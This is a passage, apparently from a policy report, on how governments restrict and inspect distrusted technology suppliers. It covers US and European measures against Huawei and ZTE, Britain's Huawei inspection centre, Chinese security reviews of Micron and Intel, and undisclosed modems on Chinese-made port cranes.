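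A more detailed story appeared in December 2021, when Bloomberg reported that a Huawei software update had carried malicious code into an Australian carrier's network in 2012. Former officials told Bloomberg that the code copied traffic, sent it to China and deleted itself after a few days, and that Chinese spies among Huawei's technicians were responsible. If true, the story fits the American argument exactly. But nobody has published the code or an official finding, and Huawei denied the story. Techdirt's *Surprise* (2022), an opinion piece hostile to the bans, complained that nobody had ever proved the accusations against the company. There is still no public proof, even from the NSA's break-in at Huawei's headquarters.

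### The Supermicro story

The best-known report of a Chinese hardware implant concerned Supermicro, a Californian manufacturer. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military agents had got tiny chips, some no bigger than a grain of rice, onto server boards that subcontractors in China made for the company. The boards had supposedly gone to almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

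The reported attack went through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on a server board that lets administrators control the machine remotely, even when the main processor is off. The implant would change instructions on their way to the controller, which would then contact the attackers' computers and fetch more code. An implant so small could do little on its own, but the controller already has wide power over the server.

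Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and the director of national intelligence said he had seen no evidence of the attack. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested a sample of boards, including types sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, which relied on 17 unnamed sources. In 2021 it published a second article, which Supermicro also rejected, describing earlier investigations of the company by American agencies.

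Security researchers have shown that such an attack could work. In December 2018 Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small device that altered a Supermicro controller's firmware as the controller read it from memory. But this doesn't show that China carried out such an attack, and the story is probably wrong, at least in its central claim. The denials and clean tests would not settle the matter alone, since companies have reasons to deny a breach and a sample can miss altered boards. The stronger evidence is the lack of an implant. If there had been chips on boards at dozens of companies, some should have been found, but eight years later nobody has shown one in public.

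If the claim about Supermicro's boards were right, the bans on Huawei and ZTE would have done little to prevent the problem. Supermicro is not under Chinese control, so a ban based on who controls the maker would not have covered its boards.

### Paying carriers to remove the equipment

Stopping new purchases did not remove the Chinese equipment already running in many small networks. Under a March 2020 law, the FCC reimburses carriers for removing and replacing it, which the industry calls "rip and replace". Most of the money goes to carriers with no more than two million customers.

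Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, so the first allocations covered only about 39.5% of each carrier's costs. By mid-2024 only five carriers had finished, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC*, a trade news report on the programme. That December, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 with proceeds from a spectrum auction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026).

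Full funding helped, but not enough for all carriers to meet the deadline of 8 May 2026. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), carriers had certified the removal of all the equipment for 53 of the 126 main applications (42%) by mid-June. The FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims, 30% of the estimated cost. Around a third of the carriers that sent progress reports had trouble getting replacement equipment, and others were short of workers or waiting for permits. According to Neenan's *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (2026), the FCC gave most of the remaining carriers more time, in one case until March 2027.

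Carriers are therefore still running equipment that the FCC declared a national security threat in 2020. The programme also covers only the equipment that carriers applied to replace. In *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that a congressional inquiry found Chinese telecom firms had kept footholds in American networks despite the federal measures.

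### Wider restrictions in 2025 and 2026

From late 2025 the FCC closed the gaps in its 2022 ban. In October 2025 it refused authorisation to any device with a radio module from a banned supplier. Reuters' *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 the FCC announced it would end imports and sales of older models it had previously allowed. The ban took effect on 16 July, but people who already own such equipment may keep using it, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

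In July the FCC extended its restrictions to "logic-bearing" components, such as processor chips. A manufacturer can no longer get authorisation for a device containing a Covered List company's chip if that company could not get authorisation for the same kind of device itself. The rule took effect on 13 October, and nine days later the FCC announced that it had blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. Manufacturers may find it hard to comply. There is no complete list of the subsidiaries whose chips they must avoid, and the list Huawei filed in 2023 did not mention HiSilicon, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

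The FCC also began to ban whole classes of products based on where they are made. It banned foreign-made drones in December 2025, foreign-made routers in March 2026, and foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots in July 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Makers can apply for exemptions. The bans cover products from allied countries as well as China, so concern about Chinese control of manufacturers cannot justify them by itself.

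With the router ban in place, the FCC's 2025 rules would have required it to forbid changes to routers that people already owned, including firmware updates that fix vulnerabilities. Officials fear that updates could be used to gain access to the routers, but American households also need them to stay secure. The FCC waived the rules, and the waiver now runs until 2029.

On 29 October 2026 the FCC voted to stop accepting tests from Chinese laboratories from December 2028. Electronics need such tests before they can go on sale. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that laboratories in China tested 82% of devices in 2025, while those in the United States tested about 4%. He warned that the Chinese laboratories could let insecure equipment through or steal designs, according to The Straits Times' *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*. These were potential risks,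 and the legal ground for the ban was that China does not give American laboratories the same access.

American companies have started to object to this reasoning. Neenan (2026), in *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*, reported that when the FCC proposed to cover still more components, several trade groups replied that it should tie any change to a specific threat and had identified none. Carr answered that other agencies make the security findings and that some businesses simply dislike having to change suppliers. The Chinese state-run Global Times article *FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese firms* (Ma, 2026) quoted experts who called the component rule political rather than evidence-based. A bipartisan House bill introduced in September would limit the Covered List to companies that a foreign adversary controls and let Congress overturn additions. The list would again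 rest on the argument used against Huawei, but the bill would not require proof of a backdoor.

### European restrictions

European governments have acted on much the same reasoning, but more slowly. In January 2020 the European Union agreed on voluntary recommendations for 5G networks, including that governments judge suppliers partly by how likely a foreign state is to interfere with them. In June 2023 the European Commission said Huawei and ZTE posed a materially higher risk than other suppliers, but by then only ten of the 27 member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude risky suppliers.

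In July 2024 Germany's carriers, which depended heavily on Huawei, agreed with the government to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and to replace the Chinese software that manages the antennas and transmission lines by the end of 2029. They could keep the antennas. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring carriers across the EU to remove high-risk suppliers. Mobile carriers would have about three years to comply once the Commission had named the suppliers. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Britain had already ordered its carriers in 2020 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, even though British specialists had been inspecting the company's code for a decade.

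## What happened when a distrusted supplier opened its products to inspection (2003 to 2021)

While the United States was shutting Huawei out, Britain kept buying from the company on condition that British specialists could inspect its products. The inspectors found hundreds of vulnerabilities. The British government did not believe that China had planted them, but it still excluded Huawei from the country's 5G networks. China made comparable arrangements with two American companies. Microsoft let Chinese officials read the Windows source code, and Intel helped Chinese engineers attach a monitor to one of its server processors.

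### The British inspection centre

BT, Britain's largest carrier, told officials in 2003 that Huawei wanted to supply its new national network, and signed a contract with the company in 2005. Officials did not tell ministers until 2006. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, who numbered 38 at the end of 2018. All of them needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and the centre removed three recruits who failed the vetting in 2017. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers. Its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), decided which products were relevant to national security.

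In 2013 a parliamentary committee criticised this arrangement because Huawei appeared to be policing itself. The government responded by setting up an Oversight Board in 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a Huawei executive was his deputy, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments and carriers. GCHQ had the final say in any disagreement. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre, and found no major concerns, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019).

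The inspectors had Huawei's source code (the instructions its programmers wrote) and equipment and test networks that imitated those of British carriers. They aimed to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years and completed 39 product evaluations in 2018.

The inspectors normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected carriers and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could delay giving Huawei the details while Britain protected its networks, as they did in 2019. The delay was reasonable, but a supplier that accepts inspection takes a risk. GCHQ also breaks into foreign networks, so Huawei had to trust it not to use the flaws against other customers.

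### Binary equivalence

Before network equipment can run source code, a program called a compiler must translate it into a binary, the form a processor can execute. Inspectors prefer to read source code because binaries are much harder to understand, but a manufacturer could show them clean code and install a binary built from something else. The centre therefore tried to compile Huawei's source code and show that the result matched the software in British networks, a match called binary equivalence.

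The comparison was difficult because the same source code does not always produce the same binary. Compilers can write the date or a folder name into their output, and two versions of a compiler may translate the same instruction differently. The centre could accept differences only if it could explain them, since an unexplained one could be a backdoor.

The centre first attempted this in 2011 and failed because it did not have all the code. Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the parts for the features British carriers had bought, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered new packages during 2017. All of them contained more code than before, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018). For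 about its first six years, then, the centre had been inspecting incomplete products, and nobody could have vouched for the missing code. The Board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything.

Even with the full code, the centre struggled to reproduce Huawei's binaries. Huawei compiled its software on virtual machines (simulated computers) that still held leftovers from earlier work. Some of its compilers were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and some gave different results depending on the machine's settings. Components with the same version number contained different code. Huawei and the centre chose four products for a trial, and by early 2018 they could reliably rebuild one, a piece of broadband equipment. British carriers could not install the rebuilt version because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked.

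By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds, and Huawei promised to provide binary equivalence for all carrier products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The NCSC doubted this would last, because Huawei was treating it as a special project for Britain and had not changed the way it normally built software.

A match would show only that the inspectors had read the right code. They could still overlook a backdoor in it, and the compiler might add one. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code. If inspectors used a compromised compiler from the manufacturer, they would reproduce the backdoor and still get a match.

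### What the inspectors found

In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the HCSEC Oversight Board still concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated, even though the Board already knew about the incomplete code and the failure to reproduce binaries. In July 2018 it lowered its verdict to "only limited assurance". It cited those problems and a new one, that some of Huawei's products relied on outside software whose support would end in 2020, although Huawei planned to support the products themselves for longer.

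The 2019 report was the harshest. The inspectors had told British carriers about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues during 2018, and the NCSC found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. Many of the defects were basic, such as default passwords and weak encryption.

The software for Huawei's 4G base station shows how bad the engineering was. One release contained 70 full copies and 304 partial copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The full copies came from four versions of the library. Whenever someone discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have had to find and fix every affected copy. A later release had only six full copies, but it still contained code that appeared to have ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

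The inspectors also examined how the base station copied data in memory. An unsafe copying function does not check whether the data fits into the space set aside for it, so an attacker may be able to send too much and overwrite neighbouring memory. Huawei's own rules required safe versions, but on one circuit board that handled traffic from outside, 11% of direct calls to one family of copying functions and 22% to another used unsafe versions. Some programmers had redefined a function with "safe" in its name so that it called the unsafe one. The NCSC thought they might have been hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

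The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference caused these defects. That seems right for most of them, because carelessness explains so many basic mistakes better than a plan does. But the inspectors could not establish the motive behind each flaw, and a planted flaw could have passed for an error, as Crypto AG's owners had intended theirs to. A Chinese agency also had little need to plant flaws when so many already existed to exploit.

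Both Huawei and its critics drew stronger conclusions than the evidence allowed. Huawei's chairman, Guo Ping, claimed in a company statement (Huawei, 2019) that the 2019 report had confirmed that its equipment had no backdoors. The report did not confirm this, and the inspectors could not have done so while they were unable to link the code they read to the software in use. The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, argued that much of the testing might be irrelevant because the tested code did not correspond to the deployed code. This is a strong objection to any claim that the equipment was free of backdoors. It matters less for the flaws the inspectors found, since they could test those on real equipment and Huawei could fix them.

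In 2019 the inspectors found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed-line equipment. Huawei patched them on time, but added a command that switched off other protections. The NCSC knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaws in Britain. The inspectors also had to examine five versions of Huawei's 5G base station because the four carriers that used it had different software. Huawei said all five came from a worldwide product line, but the HCSEC Oversight Board had no evidence of this, so Britain could not rely on inspections in other countries.

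Huawei had promised in 2018 to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering. In 2020 it fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported, but the quality of its products had not improved overall, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. Inspection had made the equipment in British networks safer but had not much changed how Huawei wrote new software.

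### Why Britain still excluded Huawei

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply part of the country's 5G networks. It barred the company from their most sensitive parts and limited its share of the rest to 35%. One condition was that HCSEC would continue its inspections.

In May 2020 the United States extended its sanctions to foreign-made chips, which upset this plan. Huawei had already begun to replace American components, and HCSEC had found that it would need to do much more hardware analysis to have the same confidence in the redesigned products. After the new restrictions, the NCSC feared that it could no longer provide sufficient assurance for some of these products. On 14 July the British government announced that carriers must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027. It made this legally binding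 in 2022.

The sanctions had also made the inspectors' work harder. HCSEC belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so it too was on the American Entity List and had trouble obtaining some of the tools it needed. In November 2020 Huawei moved HCSEC into a separate company that was not on the list.

The technical argument was a good reason to stop buying new products, because the inspectors had built up their knowledge on the old ones. It does not explain why carriers had to remove 5G equipment that Huawei had supplied before the rule change. Ministers said that the American measures affected only future equipment, and they let carriers keep older 2G, 3G and 4G equipment. Politics probably explains much of the decision to go beyond a ban on new purchases. Washington had been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei, and many of the government's own members of Parliament wanted the same. The inspectors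 had not found a backdoor, but they had not given ministers strong enough assurance to resist this pressure.

### Microsoft's arrangements in China

Microsoft launched its Government Security Program in January 2003, when several governments were considering Linux, an operating system whose source code anyone can read. China joined the following month, which gave the China Information Technology Security Certification Center, a state testing body, the right to read the Windows source code.

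Under the programme as first announced, governments could not modify the code or compile it into a working copy of Windows. Chinese reviewers could therefore look for suspicious functions, but they could not confirm that the Windows being shipped was built from the code they read (binary equivalence). British inspectors found this hard even with far more freedom. The Chinese reviewers' access also posed a risk to Microsoft's other customers, because reading source code is a good way to find vulnerabilities. American security researchers reported in 2017 that the Ministry of State Security ran the testing body.

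China later obtained some control over how Windows behaved. In 2015 Microsoft agreed to form a joint venture with China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, and in May 2017 it announced a Chinese government edition of Windows 10. Agencies could remove features such as online file storage, manage telemetry and updates, and use their own encryption algorithms. The first users included the customs service and the city of Shanghai.

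These controls were probably more useful to a suspicious government than the right to read the code. An agency could limit the data Windows sent out and decide when to accept changes from Microsoft, but it still depended on Microsoft to write the security fixes. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Beijing had ordered government offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years. Like Britain, China had inspected a foreign product for years and still wanted to stop using it.

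### The Jintide processor

The Jintide server processor instead monitored an American chip while it worked. In 2016 Intel announced that Tsinghua University in Beijing would develop a module to work with a standard Xeon, Intel's main server processor, and that the Chinese company Montage Technology would sell the combination.

The engineers placed two more chips in the same package as the Xeon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel-Tsinghua Jintide Xeon Processor* (2019), they also added chips to trace what the Xeon exchanged with its memory and with other devices. The system then compared the processor's behaviour with a model of its instruction set, the list of operations it is supposed to carry out. If the Xeon read two numbers from memory to add them and wrote back the wrong total, checking that operation should reveal the error.

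At Hot Chips, an engineering conference, in August 2019, Tsinghua's presenters said the system could catch an attack on the microcode, the built-in instructions that control how a processor performs each operation, according to AnandTech's *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*. It could not detect failures in the microarchitecture, the internal machinery that stores data temporarily and works ahead on instructions the program may not need. That gap was serious because in the Spectre attacks, which researchers disclosed in 2018, a processor leaks secrets through this machinery even though every instruction gives the correct result. The presenters had a Spectre demonstration, but they said each detection rule relied on the characteristics of a particular attack and no general rule would catch them all.

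The module would also miss a hidden function that nobody had yet triggered. If someone used a kill switch, the module might record the shutdown but could not keep the processor running. But unlike a one-time inspection, the module could keep checking the chip after Intel updated the microcode.

Jintide's customers also had to trust the company that supplied the monitor. An audience member at Hot Chips asked whether the added chips could themselves attack the server, and the presenters pointed to their encryption features. That answer would do little to reassure a foreign company with data in a Chinese data centre, since a chip that traces memory traffic would be well suited to spying.

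Montage had put Jintide into mass production by 2020 and has since launched a sixth generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *China gets Intel Xeon 6P Granite Rapids CPUs repackaged with added security*. It seems to have remained a niche product, though, and most Chinese servers with Intel processors used ordinary Xeons. TechRadar's *Chinese CPU developer reveals new semi-custom Xeon ‘Cascade Lake’ processor* explains that server makers needed special memory modules from Montage to benefit from the security features. Sales therefore do not show how many customers used the monitoring, and there is no well-known case in which it exposed a hidden function in a Xeon.

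## How China began to review and replace American chips (2013 to 2024)

While Microsoft and Intel were adapting their products for suspicious Chinese customers, Beijing was trying to reduce China's reliance on those products. Between 2013 and 2024 it gave itself legal powers to review foreign technology, barred the American memory-chip maker Micron from part of the Chinese market, and told government offices and state companies to buy Chinese products. The CAC published no technical evidence against any American chip in those years.

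### "Secure and controllable" technology

Until 2013 Chinese ministries, banks and carriers bought much of their equipment from American companies such as IBM, Cisco and Oracle. Lin (2024) writes in *China Intensifies Push to 'Delete America' From Its Technology*, a Wall Street Journal report, that the Snowden disclosures in 2013 strengthened Xi Jinping's resolve to replace this equipment. In May 2014 the government announced that it would vet important computer products for security, three days after American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking. Later that year China's banking regulator told banks that 75% of their technology had to be "secure and controllable" by 2019 and wanted suppliers to hand over source code. American companies and President Obama objected, and the regulator suspended the rules in April 2015.

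The phrase "secure and controllable" combined two demands. A product was secure if outsiders could not break into it, and controllable if nobody abroad could direct it, stop its updates or cut off its supply. An American chip with no security flaws could still fail to be controllable.

The National Security Law of July 2015 called for secure and controllable core technology and provided for security reviews. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, made these reviews compulsory for operators of "critical information infrastructure" when they buy products that might affect national security. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, the term covers communications, power, transport, water, finance, public services, online government and anything else whose failure might seriously harm the country. The law also forbids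 suppliers to install malicious programs and requires them to tell users about any function that collects their information.

### How a review works

The CAC issued interim rules for these reviews in 2017 and replaced them with the Cybersecurity Review Measures in June 2020. A revised version took effect in February 2022. DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) gives the full text of the revision, and most of what follows comes from it.

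A review can start in two ways. The buyer can file for one, and the CAC's Cybersecurity Review Office decides within ten working days whether it is necessary. Any of the government departments that run the system, such as the Ministry of State Security, can also propose a review of a product it thinks could affect national security, but the Central Commission for Cybersecurity and Informatization, a Communist Party body that Xi chairs, must approve it. DigiChina (2023), a commentary on the Micron case, said the Measures did not explicitly let regulators start a review themselves, but Article 16 seems to explicitly allow this.

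The reviewers consider whether someone could use the product to illegally control or damage infrastructure, and whether data could leak. They also consider whether the supplier obeys Chinese law, how varied the sources of supply are, and whether politics, diplomacy or trade disputes could interrupt deliveries. A final clause covers any other factor that could harm security. A product can therefore fail the review without having a flaw, and an American export ban on one Chinese company gives reviewers a reason to judge American suppliers of other Chinese companies less favourably. Suppliers must promise not to illegally take users' data or control their equipment, and not to stop deliveries or support "without reasonable grounds". An American company cannot safely make the last promise unless the Chinese government accepts a US government order to stop supply as reasonable grounds.

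The office has 30 working days for a preliminary review, or 45 in complex cases, and the other departments then have 15 to comment. If they disagree, a special procedure adds 90 working days or more. The office sends its conclusion in writing to the party under review. The Measures do not require it to publish the conclusion or the reasons, and reviewers must keep unpublished material confidential.

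China's cybersecurity review rules have no clause on appeals. A supplier that thinks the reviewers were biased or leaked its secrets can complain to the office that ran the review or to another department. No supplier is known to have overturned a Chinese cybersecurity review in court. Huawei lost its American lawsuits, but it was able to argue its case before judges and read their reasons.

China's Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025, penalises the buyer for ignoring a review. An operator that uses a product that failed its review, or never had one, must stop using it and pay a fine of one to ten times the purchase price, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A cautious buyer therefore has good reason to avoid a supplier as soon as a review looks likely.

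The CAC first used these powers publicly in July 2021, when it announced a review of the Chinese ride-hailing firm Didi two days after Didi listed its shares in New York. The Measures did not clearly cover share listings at the time, and the CAC proposed a rule on them a few days later. Didi eventually paid a fine of about $1.2 billion.

### The Micron decision

Micron was the first foreign company to face a review. The CAC announced the review on 31 March 2023 in a notice whose one substantive sentence mentioned supply-chain security and "hidden dangers" in products but did not describe any. Micron earned more than 10% of its revenue in China and said it was cooperating fully, according to *China Launches Cybersecurity Review Against Micron* (2023), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale.

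The Measures mainly provide for reviewing one product for one purpose, since a device safe enough for a factory may not be safe enough for the electricity grid. The Micron review instead covered everything the company sold in China and took seven weeks. British specialists had needed years to reproduce a handful of Huawei's software builds, so the CAC either began long before the announcement or did not look very deeply.

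On 21 May the CAC announced that Micron had failed its review. It said Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems, as translated in Bloomberg Law's *Micron Drops After China Claims Its Chips Pose Security Risk* (2023), and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The statement gave no details of the risks, as JURIST's *China bans US chip maker from critical infrastructure projects* (2023) noted, so this report grades the claim as an allegation only. It also identified no specific flaws for Micron to fix, whereas the British gave Huawei's engineers a list of flaws.

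Concern about memory products has some basis. An ordinary memory chip has no network connection and would be poorly suited to spying, but Micron also sells storage drives, which run their own firmware. In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky described spying software, widely attributed to the NSA, that could rewrite the firmware of drives from more than a dozen manufacturers and survive when the owner erased the disk. Those manufacturers included both Micron and its South Korean competitor Samsung, but the CAC did not review Samsung or cite Kaspersky's findings.

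The ban's effects went beyond its terms. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology law, reports in *China's cybersecurity association calls for national security investigation of Intel products* (2024) that some infrastructure operators removed Micron's chips from their supply chains and that companies outside the ban also became wary of buying them. In June 2023 Micron estimated that about half of its sales to customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong were at risk, equal to a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. The loss was greatest in servers. According to press reports in October 2025, Micron had decided to stop supplying data centres in China because that business had never recovered. It continued to sell memory there for cars and phones.

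### The accusations against Intel

On 16 October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China called for a review of Intel's products. According to Sun in the Chinese business site TMTPost, the association is formally an industry group, but the CAC supervises it. This let Beijing threaten Intel without committing the regulator to act.

The association's post mixed several kinds of complaint. It listed real security flaws in Intel's processors, including Downfall, Reptar and GhostRace, which independent researchers had already published. Intel took about a year to release a fix for Downfall, which partly supports the charge that it responds slowly. But GhostRace also affects processors from other companies, including AMD. The post also complained about crashes in Intel's desktop processors, a real defect that has little to do with spying, and about remote-management controllers on server boards,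 the type of component in the Supermicro story. Finally, it attacked Intel for its position on Xinjiang, how it listed Taiwan in its financial reports, and its support for American policy on chips. Engineers could not test these last complaints, which suggest that the association wanted to punish Intel as well as examine it.

The most serious charge concerned the Management Engine, a small separate computer that Intel builds into the chips around its main processors. It has its own firmware, signed by Intel, and can keep running while the machine is switched off but plugged in. On many business computers, administrators can use it to repair or erase the machine remotely. According to Lyons in The Register, the association claimed that Intel had put a backdoor into almost all its processors since 2008 as part of a "next-generation security defense system" developed by the NSA.

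This appears to refer to the High Assurance Platform, an NSA programme for secure government computers. In 2017 researchers at the Russian company Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting, apparently named after the programme, that switches off most of the Management Engine once a computer has started. Intel said it had added the setting for computer makers that supplied the American government. This is evidence that Intel gave American agencies a protection it did not tell other customers about, which Chinese officials can fairly resent. But switching off the Management Engine does not give anyone access to the computer, and the setting suggests that the American government thought the component too risky for its own sensitive machines.

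In May 2017 Intel disclosed a vulnerability in the Management Engine that let an attacker use the remote-management function without a valid password. Intel's *2025.1 IPU* (2025), a security notice, reports more high-severity flaws in the same family of firmware, which could let an attacker gain extra privileges or obtain information. Nobody has shown that Intel planted any of these flaws or that the NSA asked for them, so the claim of a deliberate backdoor remains an allegation.

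Intel replied on WeChat the next day that it had always put product safety and quality first and would clarify any concerns with the authorities, according to a Reuters report carried by CNN (2024). Intel had more to lose than Micron, since China provided over a quarter of its revenue. A ban on Intel would also have hurt China more than a ban on Micron. Chinese state agencies had ordered Intel's Xeon processors for AI work that year because the US had banned exports of Nvidia's best chips to China. The CAC did not announce a review of Intel in the months that followed. The next American chipmaker it publicly confronted was Nvidia, which it summoned over the H20 chip in July 2025.

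### Approved lists and Document 79

Changes in official purchasing affected far more equipment than the reviews did. On 26 December 2023 the finance and industry ministries told government agencies and party bodies above township level to ask for "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems when buying computers. On the same day a state testing centre published its first list of qualifying products. It named 18 processors, six operating systems and 11 databases, all from Chinese companies, according to Data Center Dynamics. The list did not include Intel, AMD or Microsoft, although the centre had access to the Windows source code.

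The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that the centre's most important criterion was how much of a product's design, development and production took place in China. Companies also had to submit their code and technical documents. The rules mainly test who controls a product, and a clean record does not make up for foreign control. The list included processors from Hygon, a Chinese company that built its first chips on a design licensed from AMD, so an AMD design could qualify if a Chinese company owned and developed it.

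China accounted for 27% of Intel's $54 billion in sales in 2023 and 15% of AMD's $23 billion, according to Capital Brief's *China blocks use of US chips in state computers*. The rules threatened only part of these Chinese sales, which totaled about $18 billion, because they covered official purchases and many of the chips go into computers that Chinese factories export. In April 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had also told China's largest telephone carriers to phase out foreign processors from their networks by 2027.

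State companies had received a similar order for software. Lin reports that in September 2022 the agency in charge of them issued a directive, known as Document 79, that required those in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027 and report their progress every quarter. Officials considered the directive so sensitive that they showed it to executives but did not let them copy it.

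Outsiders cannot check the Journal's account against the text. CSET's *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises* translates a public document from the same agency, with the same number and year, that does not mention foreign software. But that document refers to the Communist Party congress of October 2022, so it cannot have existed in September. There may well have been two documents numbered 79. The Journal's description also fits what buyers were doing. In 2018 the customs office in Ningbo, an eastern port city, asked for servers from brands such as Dell with Intel's Xeon processors, and in 2023 it asked for Chinese servers with Huawei chips.

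Some state companies delayed replacing the systems that their main business relied on because they doubted that Chinese products were stable enough. One local official recalled that in 2016 it took a whole day to open and close a spreadsheet on KylinOS, a Chinese operating system. By 2024, he compared it to Windows 7, which Microsoft released in 2009.

### Security or retaliation

American critics usually describe these measures as retaliation or as protection for Chinese industry. The consultancy Trivium China's *Cybersecurity Association of China calls for cybersecurity review into Intel* (2024) called the review system a "political pressure mechanism". Chinese officials say they are protecting national security. If they are mainly retaliating, their measures should closely follow American ones and hit companies that China can easily replace. If security is the main motive, the policy should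 be older than the American export controls and treat similar products alike.

| Chinese measure | American or allied measure shortly before |
|---|---|
| May 2014: security vetting of computer products announced | Charges against five Chinese army officers, three days earlier |
| May 2019: draft of the Cybersecurity Review Measures | Huawei put on the Entity List, the same month |
| September 2022: Document 79 | Order to Nvidia to stop selling its best AI chips to China, in August |
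| 31 March 2023: Micron review | Japanese limits on exports of chipmaking equipment, the same day |
| 26 December 2023: first list of approved processors | Tighter limits on AI chips, in October |
| 16 October 2024: call for a review of Intel | Proposed ban on Chinese technology in connected cars, in September |

Most of the table is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. After 2018 Washington announced new restrictions so often that almost any Chinese measure would have come within two or three months of one, and a list of approved processors takes longer than that to prepare. Retaliation also cannot explain why the policy began, because Beijing set its target for the banks in 2014, years before the United States restricted chip exports to China on any large scale. But the American controls surely made the policy more urgent.

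The Micron review, by contrast, appears to have been connected to the technology dispute with the United States. The CAC opened it on the day that Japan, at American urging, announced its equipment controls, and published the result on the last day of a summit in Hiroshima at which the G7 countries criticised economic coercion. In December 2022, Washington had put YMTC, China's leading maker of storage chips and a competitor of Micron, on the Entity List. Chinese buyers could turn to Samsung, SK Hynix or Chinese manufacturers, so a ban on Micron did China little harm. Commentators in China also connected the review to the dispute. Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing quoted by DigiChina, wrote that anyone following the dispute would understand the reason for the review, and pointed to Washington's frequent changes to its export rules.

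The CAC's decision on Micron was probably mainly retaliation, which was easy to carry out because the CAC's rules never required it to show a flaw. Hong's remark also allows a more generous reading, that the CAC worried the United States might cut off Micron's deliveries, and the Measures would permit a finding on that ground. But the CAC said it had found security problems in the products, which is a different claim, and American controls could also disrupt supplies from South Korean companies that use American equipment.

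Procurement rules are harder to attribute to one motive. A rule that favours Chinese designs helps Chinese companies, but it also protects ministries from a foreign cut-off, which ZTE's near-collapse in 2018 had shown to be a real danger. On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted sales to China of the fast memory used in AI chips and added 140 companies to the Entity List. The next day four Chinese industry associations warned their members that American chips were no longer safe or reliable. They cited unpredictable American controls and did not claim to have found anything in the chips.

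## Undisclosed radios and remote shutdown in Chinese-made cranes, inverters and buses (2021 to 2026)

Investigators reported specific parts in Chinese-made cranes, solar inverters and buses, whereas Chinese regulators restricted American chips without naming a suspicious part in any of them. The reported parts were mostly cellular modems, which connect a machine to the mobile phone network. A manufacturer can use such a modem to diagnose faults and install firmware updates, and perhaps also to stop the machine. Nobody has published evidence that the Chinese government has used one for sabotage. But in November 2024 a Chinese company's inverters stopped working in American homes because the company had not approved them for sale in the United States.

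### Modems on port cranes

ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned company, built nearly 80% of the cranes that load and unload container ships at American ports, according to *House Committee Warns of Chinese Cranes Threat to U.S. Port Security* (Schuler, 2024). In March 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FBI had searched a ship delivering ZPMC cranes to Baltimore in 2021 and found intelligence-gathering equipment on board. The FBI has not publicly described the equipment, which may not have been part of a crane.

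Two committees of the House of Representatives then investigated the cranes. By early 2024 they had learned of more than a dozen modems on crane components at one port and one more in a server room at a second port. The committee chairmen wrote, in a letter quoted by the trade newsletter WTTL, that no contract between the ports and ZPMC covered the modems. They could not establish what the modems were for or when they were installed. Some port employees thought the modems were for maintenance, monitoring or collecting usage data.

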